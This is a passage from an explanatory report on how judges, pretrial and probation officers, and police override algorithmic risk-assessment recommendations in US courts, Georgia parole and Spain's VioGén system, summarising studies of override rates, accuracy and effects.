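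Human review can also be valuable apart from catching errors, because a person can listen to an objection, explain a decision and take responsibility for it. This may matter to someone facing removal even if the outcome stays the same. Article 22 seems partly to protect this interest, since its safeguards include a chance to express a view and contest the decision. IPIC's review offers little of this at present. The caseworker sees a recommendation that the person it concerns usually doesn't know exists.

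## US courts: judges and release or sentencing recommendations

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what terms. Many courts give the judge a risk score and a recommendation. Judges are more independent than Home Office caseworkers or ICE officers, and many override the advice freely. In one large city, judges released more than half of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining, whereas ICE officers almost never override advice to detain. Researchers have also tested whether judges' overrides improve on the algorithm, which is rarely possible elsewhere.

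### From a score to a recommendation

Many pretrial tools score a defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again by adding up points. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the table that Kentucky used from March 2011. A pending case added 7 points, and an earlier missed court date, a misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 each. Someone with all four had 13 points, which Kentucky classed as moderate risk. Having no verified means of support added 1 more point, which moved the same person to high risk.

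Officials then choose a second table or rule that turns the risk level into a recommendation. In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, a sum that defendants must pay to leave jail. This was much more lenient than existing practice. The two levels covered 90% of cases, but judges had been releasing people without money bail in only about 32%. The recommendation applied to scores below 14. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) calculates that a recommendation matching the judges' existing practice would have applied only to scores below 4.

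Other places use different rules. Virginia combines the risk level with the type of charge, so two people with the same level can get different recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a large mid-Atlantic city that gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A 6 for new arrest always leads to a recommendation to detain. The tool recommends detention in about 16% of cases, release without conditions in about 25%, release with phone check-ins in 11%, and release with in-person check-ins in 48%.

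### What pretrial officers do before the judge sees the score

Pretrial officers, who work for the court or a separate agency, collect the facts and write the report that the judge reads. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in this process, 48 of them in Virginia, and found that officers can change a recommendation in several ways.

Some of these changes happen before there is a score. Virginia's tool asks whether the defendant has a job. One officer counted anyone who worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and ignored odd jobs. Another officer admitted changing the answers on employment and drug use when a defendant was close to a cut-off, to see whether the recommendation changed. If it did, the officer sometimes kept the more lenient answer. The court sees only the resulting score, so nobody would count this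 as an override.

Officers in Virginia can also override the recommendation openly, with a short written explanation to the court. Under state guidelines, they should do this in no more than 15% of cases. But officers can describe "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances without formally overriding the recommendation, and some use these comments to get around the limit.

Fear of blame was a common reason for an upward override. One officer recommended against release in rape cases whatever the tool advised, preferring to "let the judge override me" so that the agency would not be responsible for a later crime. After prosecutors blamed its staff for a recommendation, another agency printed a disclaimer on its reports saying that the recommendation came from a computer. Other officers disagreed with the tool's aims. One recommended detention for homeless heroin users who might die if released,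 a danger that the tool was not designed to predict.

Virginia's tool requires an interview in jail, so sometimes a defendant has no score. Officers suspected that some jail staff, to avoid arranging the interview, falsely reported that defendants had refused it. A public defender said courts then held the supposed refusal against the defendant.

Kentucky limits some of this variation by calculating scores in state-run call centres, using a tool that needs no interview. Its officers still write reports that can persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation. Riley's interviews show how officers can influence a case, but not how often they do. In the mid-Atlantic city, officers formally recommended an override in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention.

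### How often judges override in each direction

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges usually decided based on the written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

The tool's recommendation seems to have influenced the judges. The share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cut-off where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Defendants just above and just below the cut-off posed similar risks, so risk alone can't explain such a large drop. But the score on the report also changed from 5 to 6 at this point, and some judges may have reacted to the score instead of the recommendation.

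The judges still overrode the tool often. The table applies the paper's percentages to 1,000 defendants.

| Tool's recommendation | Defendants | Override rate | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 840 | 12% | About 100, all upward |
| Detain | 160 | 54% | About 86, all downward |

Judges were more than four times as likely to override a recommendation to detain as a recommendation to release. Upward overrides still outnumbered downward ones, because the tool recommended release much more often.

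Some of the upward overrides may have been unintentional. The researchers counted defendants as detained if they stayed in jail because they couldn't pay bail. A judge who set bail at $5,000 might have expected the defendant to pay.

### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

A judge who releases more people will usually release some riskier ones, so a higher rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) doesn't prove that the judge is worse at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, without using the tool's official cut-off. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of the 80 commit misconduct. The researchers rank the defendants by score and estimate how many would have committed misconduct if the court had released the 80 with the lowest scores. If the answer is only 11, the algorithm ranked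 the defendants better than the judge did.

The researchers use differences between judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Because of how the court assigns judges to shifts, it is largely a matter of chance which judge decides a case, so all the judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone who scores below a given level, so the misconduct rate among the people they release is close to the true average for that whole group. The researchers plot every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate, draw a line through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Repeating this at different score levels shows how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

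By this measure, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers estimate that following the algorithm's ranking would have prevented about 300 cases of misconduct a year without detaining more people, and that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The published version reports the same 90% figure and still finds that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

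The comparison with random release is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm, with a margin of error from about 41% to 97% of judges. It also implies, surprisingly, that the people judges detained would have been less likely to commit misconduct than the people they released. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. Extending the line gives an estimated rate of 14.7% if everyone had been released. For both figures to be right, the detained defendants would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%. If the true rate for all defendants were 16.5%, which is within the margin of error, the rate for the detained would be about 19%, higher than for those released.

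The result for the algorithm was more robust. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They got similar results when they gave more weight to serious crimes, so the judges were probably not just accepting more missed court dates in exchange for fewer violent offences.

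Money bail may account for some of the judges' poor performance. It can keep a low-risk person in jail for lack of money and release a high-risk person who has savings. The weaker judges used it more often, and among defendants who had paid bail, they did worse than the other judges. Replacing these judges' decisions with the algorithm's would therefore improve both the prediction of risk and the method of detaining people.

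### The judges who beat the algorithm

About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This doesn't seem to be luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half. The better judges overrode the tool at least as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had about the same experience and political affiliations as the others, but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

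The better and weaker judges apparently differed in how they used facts that the tool ignored. The researchers built a model that imitated judges' decisions using only the tool's inputs. The better judges outperformed the model's imitation of them, which suggests that the additional facts helped, while the weaker judges did worse than their imitation. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, for example, and too little to warnings that pretrial officers had added. They also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

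In a survey about money bail decisions, the better ("high-skill") judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. These comparisons are rough because the estimates for individual judges are imprecise. The high-skill group includes every judge with more than a 10% chance of beating the algorithm, so some of them probably did not beat it.

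The finding is also hard to turn into a rule, because banning overrides would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges, and a court can't reliably identify the best judges from these data. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the additional facts that the best judges use.

The RAND report *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that when a risk assessment tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from it often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, area and previous occupation helped predict how often the judge followed the tool, but half of the variation remained unexplained.

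The judges who followed the tool's advice most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least. Yet defendants assigned to each group of judges reoffended at the same rate, and racial gaps in detention were smaller where judges followed the tool more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the stricter judges could release more people without harming public safety. That seems likely, provided the stricter judges would get similar results if they changed their habits.

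### Kentucky: a recommendation as cover

Kentucky introduced its recommendations after its risk scores, so Albright could study the effect of the recommendations separately. A pretrial officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail and described the case, and the judge decided in a few minutes. Officers could choose whether to tell the judge the risk level until June 2011, when they had to start reporting it and passing on a recommendation against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

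Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after this change, using high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation, as the comparison group. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The change should have had little effect if recommendations matter only because judges learn about risk from them.

Albright also compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. Those just below 14 points were more likely to avoid money bail than those just above, by 6.5 percentage points before the change and 12.7 afterwards. Because only 16% of defendants with 14 points avoided money bail, the additional 6.2 percentage points amount to a rise of about 40%. Part of this rise could come from judges who had not asked about the risk level before. Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases,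 and that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions near the cut-off by 30% to 40%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. In a simplified version of Albright's model, a judge weighs the expected blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime against the expected blame for keeping someone in jail. Suppose money bail leads to detention half of the time, and each detention brings the judge 2 units of blame. Setting money bail then brings 1 unit on average. If a crime after a lenient decision brings 10 units, the judge will set money bail for anyone with more than a 10% chance of misconduct. If the judge can point to the legislature's recommendation and the blame for such a crime falls to 5 units, the threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk would then be released without money bail, although the estimated risk is the same.

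The best evidence for a separate effect comes from defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Judges have little need for a score to see that these defendants are low-risk, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points.

This shows that the recommendation did more than inform judges, but not that fear of blame was the reason. Judges may have thought they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Albright writes more cautiously in the paper's official abstract that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions", which could include any of these explanations. Blame did matter to Virginia's pretrial officers, although it led them to recommend detention.

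### Effects that fade

Other research on Kentucky is less encouraging about the law's overall effect. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes an evaluation by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, which found that the share of all defendants released without money bail rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level. An American Constitution Society brief (2018) also reports that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, although some judges followed the recommendations much more closely than others.

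The two Kentucky results conflict less than they appear to. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, and Albright excluded those offences. If judges had usually released such defendants without money bail, no longer having them in court would lower the overall release rate and hide some of the recommendation's effect. A fall in money bail can also have little effect on the jail population if many of the defendants would have paid. Albright's main estimate averages the two years after the change, so it doesn't show by itself whether judges gradually returned to their old habits.

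The clearest case of a risk tool's effects fading comes from a large Texas county that introduced one overnight. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared decisions just before and just after the change. Judges' use of bonds that required no payment rose by 6.5% and detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months. Violent crime by defendants awaiting trial did not increase, though there were some signs that nonviolent crime did.

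### The trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge saw the tool's scores. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Judges who saw the scores also saw an overall recommendation, which they could accept, change or ignore.

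The tool had little overall effect on judges' decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a later analysis of the trial, found that the tool did not significantly improve the accuracy of those decisions. It also found that automatically following the tool's recommendations would generally have led to worse decisions than the judges made.

The Dane County analysis and the mid-Atlantic study, in which an algorithm outperformed 90% of judges, tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The Dane County analysis tested the recommendations as they stood, including the local rule for when to impose cash bail. If that rule is too strict, many recommendations can be wrong even when the tool ranks defendants well. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem in the mid-Atlantic study by matching the algorithm to each judge's release rate. The places,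 tools and judges also differed, so neither result shows whether algorithms are better than judges in general.

The result of a randomised trial can also depend on which judges take part. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reassigns some of the Dane County cases to simulated judges with different biases and measures how far the estimated effect moves. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial of the same tool in Utah, where the researchers could see all the information that judges had. They don't have to guess what else influenced the judges, so it is easier to compare judges alone, judges with the tool and the tool alone.

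Across the wider literature, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Race, and what an online experiment can show

Green and Chen tested for selective adherence by race in 2018, with 554 people recruited online. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants, including their race, and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested if released. The researchers randomly chose which participants also saw a risk score, and paid a bonus for accurate estimates. All the defendants had been released before trial, so the researchers knew whether each had missed court or been arrested.

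Green and Chen measured the score's influence by comparing the average estimates of people who saw it with those of people who didn't. Suppose people without the score estimate a defendant's risk at 30%, the score is 50%, and people who see it estimate 40%. That estimate is halfway between 30% and 50%, so the score's influence is 0.5.

When the score was higher than participants' unaided estimate, it influenced them 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants than for white defendants. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a higher risk than the score did when the defendant was Black. Participants who saw the score were less accurate than the score itself, and the most confident participants tended to do worse.

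An experiment with lay people can show that a score does not necessarily remove bias and that people can respond to it unequally even when they are paid to be accurate, but not how large the effect is among judges. The participants had little at stake, never saw a defendant, and estimated risks instead of deciding whether to jail anyone. Judges have legal training and more practice, but they also face public blame and have habits from thousands of earlier cases, so their bias could be smaller or larger. Green and Chen say researchers need to test whether judges behave the same way.

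Evidence on racial disparities from real courts is mixed. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites work by Albright which found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Stevenson's evaluation found no effect on racial disparities in Kentucky. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps among defendants with the same potential for misconduct than the algorithm would have. These judges also tended to be more accurate than the others.

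### Virginia: leniency for young defendants

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider only the risk of misconduct when deciding on bail, so an override that increases misconduct at the same release rate is a mistake by the legal standard. Sentencing judges also consider how much punishment a person deserves, so they may accept a prediction and still override it, as Allegheny County's screeners may.

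Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders, a low score led to a recommendation against jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the maximum recommended sentence. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to both kinds of score. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for the lenient recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations against jail or prison.

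Judges were particularly reluctant to follow the tool when it gave a young person a high score. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. After Virginia introduced the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

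This helps explain why the tool did not achieve its aims. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, so overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed about the same. If judges had become better at choosing whom to lock up, reoffending should have fallen, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The version published in 2024 also found no detectable gain in public safety and attributed this to judges' departures, which suggest they had other aims.

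The tool may also have given judges little useful information. Even the researchers' own model explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. It could still sort many defendants into higher-risk and lower-risk groups, but judges may already have known much of this.

Racial disparities did not clearly change statewide, but they grew in the courts where judges responded most to the tool. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges there were more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same high scores.

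For sex offenders, the tool could only recommend longer sentences, yet sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection by helping them defend a shorter sentence, even though the tool had not recommended one. In interviews, many judges confirmed that they had more to fear from mistaken releases. Albright proposes the same kind of protection for Kentucky. Neither study measured blame directly, and Stevenson and Doleac inferred its role from sentences and interviews.

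### Pennsylvania: a tool that judges ignored

Pennsylvania introduced its own sentencing tool in July 2020. The tool adds up points for age, gender, earlier convictions and other facts, but the judge never sees the score. If the score is low or high, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information", which means the judge should consider ordering a report on the defendant's background. If the score is in the middle, the form shows "NA". The state hoped that the reports would help judges find people suited to alternatives to prison.

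Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it changing a decision to order a report. Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk tools than most. The commission's data also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

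Pruss argues that judges ignored the tool mainly for three organisational reasons, though distrust of algorithms was also a reason. Several judges who ignored it supported risk assessment elsewhere, and many wanted more data when sentencing.

Judges already had settled habits about background reports. Some ordered them in every case that went to trial and others almost never did. In several counties, including the two largest, the reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant.

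Years of public criticism that risk scores would reinforce racial bias had also led the commission to stop showing the scores, the part of the tool that judges might have used. This may have prevented some harm, but it left judges with the same two words for the safest defendants and the most dangerous ones.

Many judges did not know what the tool was or where to find its result. One judge, who did not believe their county was using it, phoned a supervising judge during the interview with Pruss. The pandemic had disrupted the commission's training, but Pruss suspects a wider problem with how judges receive information. Another judge attended an online training session while answering Pruss's questions.

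Judges who ignored the tool may have spared some defendants a longer wait in jail. A background report can take 60 days or more, and many low-risk defendants face only short sentences. Following the tool's advice could have kept such defendants in jail for weeks just to determine whether they were suitable for release. Probation officers were also relieved that judges had not ordered many new reports, because the state had given the officers no additional staff to write them.

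## US probation and parole: officers who raise the risk level

People on probation serve a sentence in the community, and people on parole have left prison before their sentence ends. An officer supervises them, and many agencies use a risk score to decide how closely. Unlike a judge's decision to detain someone before trial, a supervision officer's override usually leaves the person in the community, so researchers can see who was arrested again. But closer supervision may have prevented some arrests, which makes the arrest records harder to interpret.

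### The federal tool and its two kinds of override

US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), mostly for people who have finished a prison term. In the original version, the officer scored 15 items covering criminal history, education and work, drugs and alcohol, relationships, and attitude to supervision. The total, from 0 to 18 points, put the person at one of four risk levels.

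*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) describes how officers supervised people at each risk level. The table covers people whose risk level officers had not overridden. Contacts include meetings with the person and calls and visits to employers, relatives and treatment providers.

| Risk level | Points | Contacts per month | Received treatment paid for by the probation office | Arrested within 12 months |
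|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–5 | 1.1 | 10% | 4% |
| Low/moderate | 6–9 | 1.7 | 25% | 11% |
| Moderate | 10–12 | 2.5 | 40% | 21% |
| High | 13–18 | 3.3 | 49% | 32% |

An officer who thinks the level is wrong can ask to change it. A "policy override" is available for four groups: people convicted of sex offences, persistently violent people, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. An officer can also request a "discretionary override" for any other reason, but must justify it in detail. A supervisor has to approve both kinds.

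Officers can choose whether to use a policy override, despite its name. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (2018) says they may use one if they believe the score is not appropriate. The policy was closest to a fixed rule for people with sex offences. At the time, it recommended that officers start them at the highest level while investigating, then move down those who turned out not to be dangerous. Such an override was partly a precaution, so it did not necessarily mean the officer expected the person to reoffend.

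### How often officers raised the level

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people whose first assessment took place between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the risk level for 27,480 of them, or 10.6%. They lowered the level in only about 250 of these cases, roughly 1%. People rated high can only be moved down, and officers did this for 33 of roughly 22,000.

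Just under half of the overrides were policy overrides for sex offences, and 93% of those put the person at the highest level. Of the people in this group whom the tool had rated low, nine in ten went straight to high. Discretionary overrides were about as common but usually raised the person by only one level. White people made up 35% of the sample but 54% of those with an override, mainly because they received most of the sex-offence overrides.

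The most common reason officers gave for discretionary overrides was drug or alcohol problems, which the PCRA already scores. More than half of the reasons concerned something it measures, so the same fact could raise a person's level twice. This overlap suggests that many officers were not correcting an omission in the tool. Some officers also raised the level because the person wore a location monitor or owed fines, which means more work for the officer but not necessarily more danger to the public.

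In a Canadian study by Guay and Parent, described by Cohen and colleagues, officers lowered the risk level more often than they raised it, with 144 overrides down and 93 up. The tool's predictions still became less accurate for the people whose levels were changed.

### Why the new levels predicted arrests less well

The 2020 study measured ranking accuracy with the AUC, which compares pairs of people, and counted a tie as half.

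Suppose an officer overrides the risk levels of four people. Ana was rated low and Ben low/moderate, and neither is arrested. Cal was rated low/moderate and Dee moderate, and both are arrested. There are four ways to pair an arrested person with one who was not. The original levels rank the arrested person higher in three pairs and tie Cal with Ben in the fourth. The tie counts as half, so the AUC is 3.5 out of 4, or 0.88. If the officer moves all four to high, every pair is a tie and the AUC falls to 0.5, the same as chance. If the officer instead raises each person by one level, the order and the AUC stay the same.

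The study calculated the AUC only for people with overrides, using arrests within 24 months.

| Type of override | People | AUC of the original level | AUC of the new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offence | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The sex-offence result was almost unavoidable, because a risk level that contains nearly everyone can't distinguish between them. The discretionary result is better evidence of officers' judgement. Officers could have improved the ranking by raising the risk levels of people the tool had underrated, but they made it somewhat worse. Similarly, Angelova and colleagues found that most judges' pretrial overrides were no better than random.

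Accuracy fell much less across the whole system, because about nine in ten people had no override. Based on a rough calculation from the arrest rates in the 2016 study, the AUC for everyone under supervision was about 0.70 with the original risk levels and 0.67 with the levels after overrides.

Cohen and Lowenkamp do not recommend banning overrides, although they work for the office that runs the PCRA and Lowenkamp led its development. Officers who could not override might change their answers on the assessment to get the level they wanted, as some of Virginia's pretrial officers do. The researchers suggest using overrides sparingly. They also report that federal policy on sex offences now requires officers to finish a background investigation before assigning a supervision level.

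### Did closer supervision prevent arrests?

Overrides affected how closely people were supervised. In the 2016 study, people whom officers moved from low to high risk had 3.1 contacts a month, nearly as many as people who scored as high risk. Across the 1,272 people moved this way, that was about 2,500 extra contacts a month.

Their arrest rates, however, stayed close to those of other people with the same original level.

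| Original level | Arrested within 12 months, no override | Arrested within 12 months, raised to high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |

The simplest explanation is that the officers had not spotted any extra risk and the extra supervision made no difference. Officers might instead have picked people who were more dangerous, and closer supervision might have lowered their arrests to the usual rate. To explain the whole table, these two effects would have to cancel out almost exactly at all three levels, which seems unlikely. They could still cancel out for a smaller group, such as people with drug problems who received treatment.

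Cohen and colleagues reject the idea that supervision explains the low arrest rates of people moved to higher levels. They point out that 15.0% of people with overrides were arrested, whether grouped by original or new level. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because both totals count the same arrests of the same people and would match however many other arrests supervision had prevented.

The 2020 study also matched about 25,000 people who had overrides with people who had similar scores and no override. The odds of arrest were 57% lower for those with overrides. However, the statistical model compared people at the same final level, so someone whom an officer had raised to high was compared with people who had scored high and were more likely to be arrested in the first place. The lower odds are therefore weak evidence of a large benefit from supervision.

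### The Georgia parole study

In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) found a more favourable result for upward overrides. Anuar Assamidanov was an economist at Claremont Graduate University, and Nicholas Powell works for the Georgia Department of Community Supervision (DCS), which provided the data. The paper is dated October 2023 but appeared on the Justice Speakers Institute's website in March 2026. It seems to have no journal version, and the DCS list of its research, which runs to June 2026, does not include the paper.

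The study uses records of people released on parole from 2013 to 2015. These records appear to be the ones in a public dataset, the Office of Justice Programs' *NIJ's Recidivism Challenge Full Dataset* (2021), so other researchers could probably check the results.

Georgia's tool gave each person a score from 1 to 10. It recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialized, the strictest level, for 9 and 10. Assamidanov and Powell studied 8,352 people with scores of 5, 6, 8 or 9, the scores on either side of each change in recommendation. Two of the paper's tables swap the numbers of upward and downward overrides. The paper's averages add up only if 941 were upward and 1,254 downward, so these officers lowered the level more often than they raised it.

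| Recommended level | Arrested within 3 years: officer followed it | Officer raised it | Officer lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5% | 51.8% | Not possible |
| High | 63.3% | 56.3% | 62.4% |
| Specialized | 68.1% | Not possible | 66.6% |

The researchers estimate that upward overrides reduced the chance of arrest by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points, depending on which other factors they controlled for. They found no significant effect of downward overrides. They conclude that officers are good at choosing who needs stricter supervision and can relax supervision for others without causing more crime.

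### Whether the Georgia result is causal

According to the paper, officers were randomly assigned to parolees. If so, the researchers could have compared people whose officers often raised the risk level with people whose officers rarely did. But their main equation does not include which officer a person had, so the estimates do not use the random assignment.

Restricting the study to scores near the cut-offs doesn't solve the problem either. It still compares people who received an override with people who did not, and officers could choose whom to override just as selectively near a cut-off as anywhere else. A different comparison, between people who score 5 and people who score 6, could show what a stricter recommendation does, because the two groups may be much alike.

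People with upward overrides had served longer in prison than the other group (2.5 years on average, against 1.7) and had more convictions for violence. Assamidanov and Powell infer that officers picked people who were more likely to reoffend, which would make the true benefit of supervision even larger than their estimate. But these people were also slightly older and had fewer earlier arrests for felonies, property crimes and drugs, all of which usually predict a lower chance of another arrest. An officer might reasonably worry about a person with one serious assault, although someone with a string of thefts is more likely to be arrested again. The estimate could therefore be too low or too high.

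Part of the estimated effect also comes from an uneven comparison. The simplest estimate, 7.4 points, compares everyone whose level an officer raised with everyone whose officer followed the recommendation. The second group includes people already at the specialized level, who had the highest arrest rate and could not be moved higher. Comparing only people with the same recommendation reduces the gap to about 5.3 points, before adjusting for any other differences. The same correction turns a 1.5-point rise in arrests after downward overrides into a fall of about 1 point.

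The lowest published estimate, 5.2 points, has a different weakness because it adjusts for supervision activities that happen after the override, such as drug tests and attendance at programmes. If an override helps by getting someone into a programme, adjusting for attendance hides part of the override's benefit.

It is also odd that more supervision appears to reduce arrests while less supervision does not increase them. Officers may have been skilled enough to lower the level only for people who did not need the extra supervision. Or supervision may have had little effect either way, and officers may have raised the level for people who were already less likely to be arrested.

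Even a true fall in arrests might not mean that people behaved better. Officers who see someone more often may catch more breaches of parole rules and send the person back to prison, where a new arrest is less likely. The study doesn't report how much of the three years people spent in custody.

The Georgia study therefore shows an association, and a causal effect is plausible but unproven. DCS summarises another study, which linked home visits to fewer arrests among more than 26,000 people on parole in the state. That finding makes it more plausible that contact with an officer can help, but officers may also find it easier to visit people who are already doing well.

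### A forecast and an intervention

The federal and Georgia findings can both be true, because an override can be a poor forecast and still help the person. Suppose an officer moves 100 people from low/moderate to high, and 11 are arrested. People at the high level normally have 32 arrests per 100, so the forecast looks poor. But if 20 would have been arrested under ordinary supervision, the override prevented nine arrests.

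An override may also help someone who is not at unusual risk, because a risk level predicts who will be arrested, not whom supervision will help. A person with an average chance of arrest might respond very well to drug treatment, while a person at high risk might not respond at all.

To tell these possibilities apart, an agency would need a group of people for whom officers requested an upward override but did not get one. It could create this group by letting officers make requests as usual and granting a randomly chosen half of them. The invented figures below show the share of people with low/moderate scores who were arrested.

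| What officers and supervision can do | No override requested | Requested, not granted | Requested and granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers spot extra risk, and supervision reduces it | 11% | 20% | 11% |
| Officers spot extra risk, but supervision doesn't help | 11% | 20% | 20% |
| Officers spot no extra risk, but supervision helps | 11% | 11% | 7% |
| Officers spot no extra risk, and supervision doesn't help | 11% | 11% | 11% |

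Comparing the first two columns of percentages tests the officer's forecast, and comparing the last two tests the effect of the supervision. Existing studies have no figures for the middle column. The federal arrest rates fit both the first row and the last. Georgia's rates look most like the third row, but they would also fit the first if supervision more than offset the extra risk.

Such a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 11%, but about 3,500 in each group to detect a fall from 11% to 9%. Federal officers made more than 13,000 discretionary overrides in five years, so even the larger trial might be feasible. An agency could leave out people whom officers considered an immediate danger and test only one-level increases, where the case for closer supervision is least certain.

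Without a trial, researchers could compare people just below and just above a cut-off, such as 9 and 10 points on the PCRA. This would show whether a higher level reduces arrests for people near the cut-off, but not whether officers choose the right people to raise. If fewer people now start at the highest level because of the change in federal policy on sex offences, researchers could also check whether arrests rose among those who would previously have started there.

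## Police in Spain and Chicago: risk levels with fixed duties and a list without instructions

Like US probation officers, Spanish police use a risk level to decide how much attention a case gets. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer answers a questionnaire in a system called VioGén, which calculates the level. Each level carries duties that the police must perform, such as guarding the woman or checking on the man she reported. By contrast, in 2013 Chicago's police department gave commanders a list of people at high risk of gun violence but little guidance on what to do about them.

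### From a questionnaire to a risk level

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007. By January 2025 police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women, according to the ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), the protocol for the current version.

The officer investigating the complaint fills in the form, never the woman. The questions cover the violence she reports, the man's history and her circumstances. The official manual, Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), gives examples such as earlier assaults, breaches of court orders and violence against previous partners. Officers can answer "don't know", but under the protocol they should do so as rarely as possible and check the woman's account against witnesses and documents. They must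 complete a first assessment before she leaves the station and have up to 72 hours to revise it.

The system then adds up the answers using fixed weights, as Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* explains. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has long been in charge of VioGén, told AlgorithmWatch for its article *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* that the items most closely linked to repeat violence count for more, but he would not disclose the formula. The ministry says that the system does not learn from past cases or adjust its own cut-offs.

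VioGén also checks for combinations of answers that point to very serious or lethal violence. When it detects one, it marks the case as having "special relevance" and produces a notice for the judge and prosecutor that recommends further assessment.

### What each level requires

The table gives examples of the duties in the 2025 protocol. At each risk level, police must also perform the duties of the levels below it.

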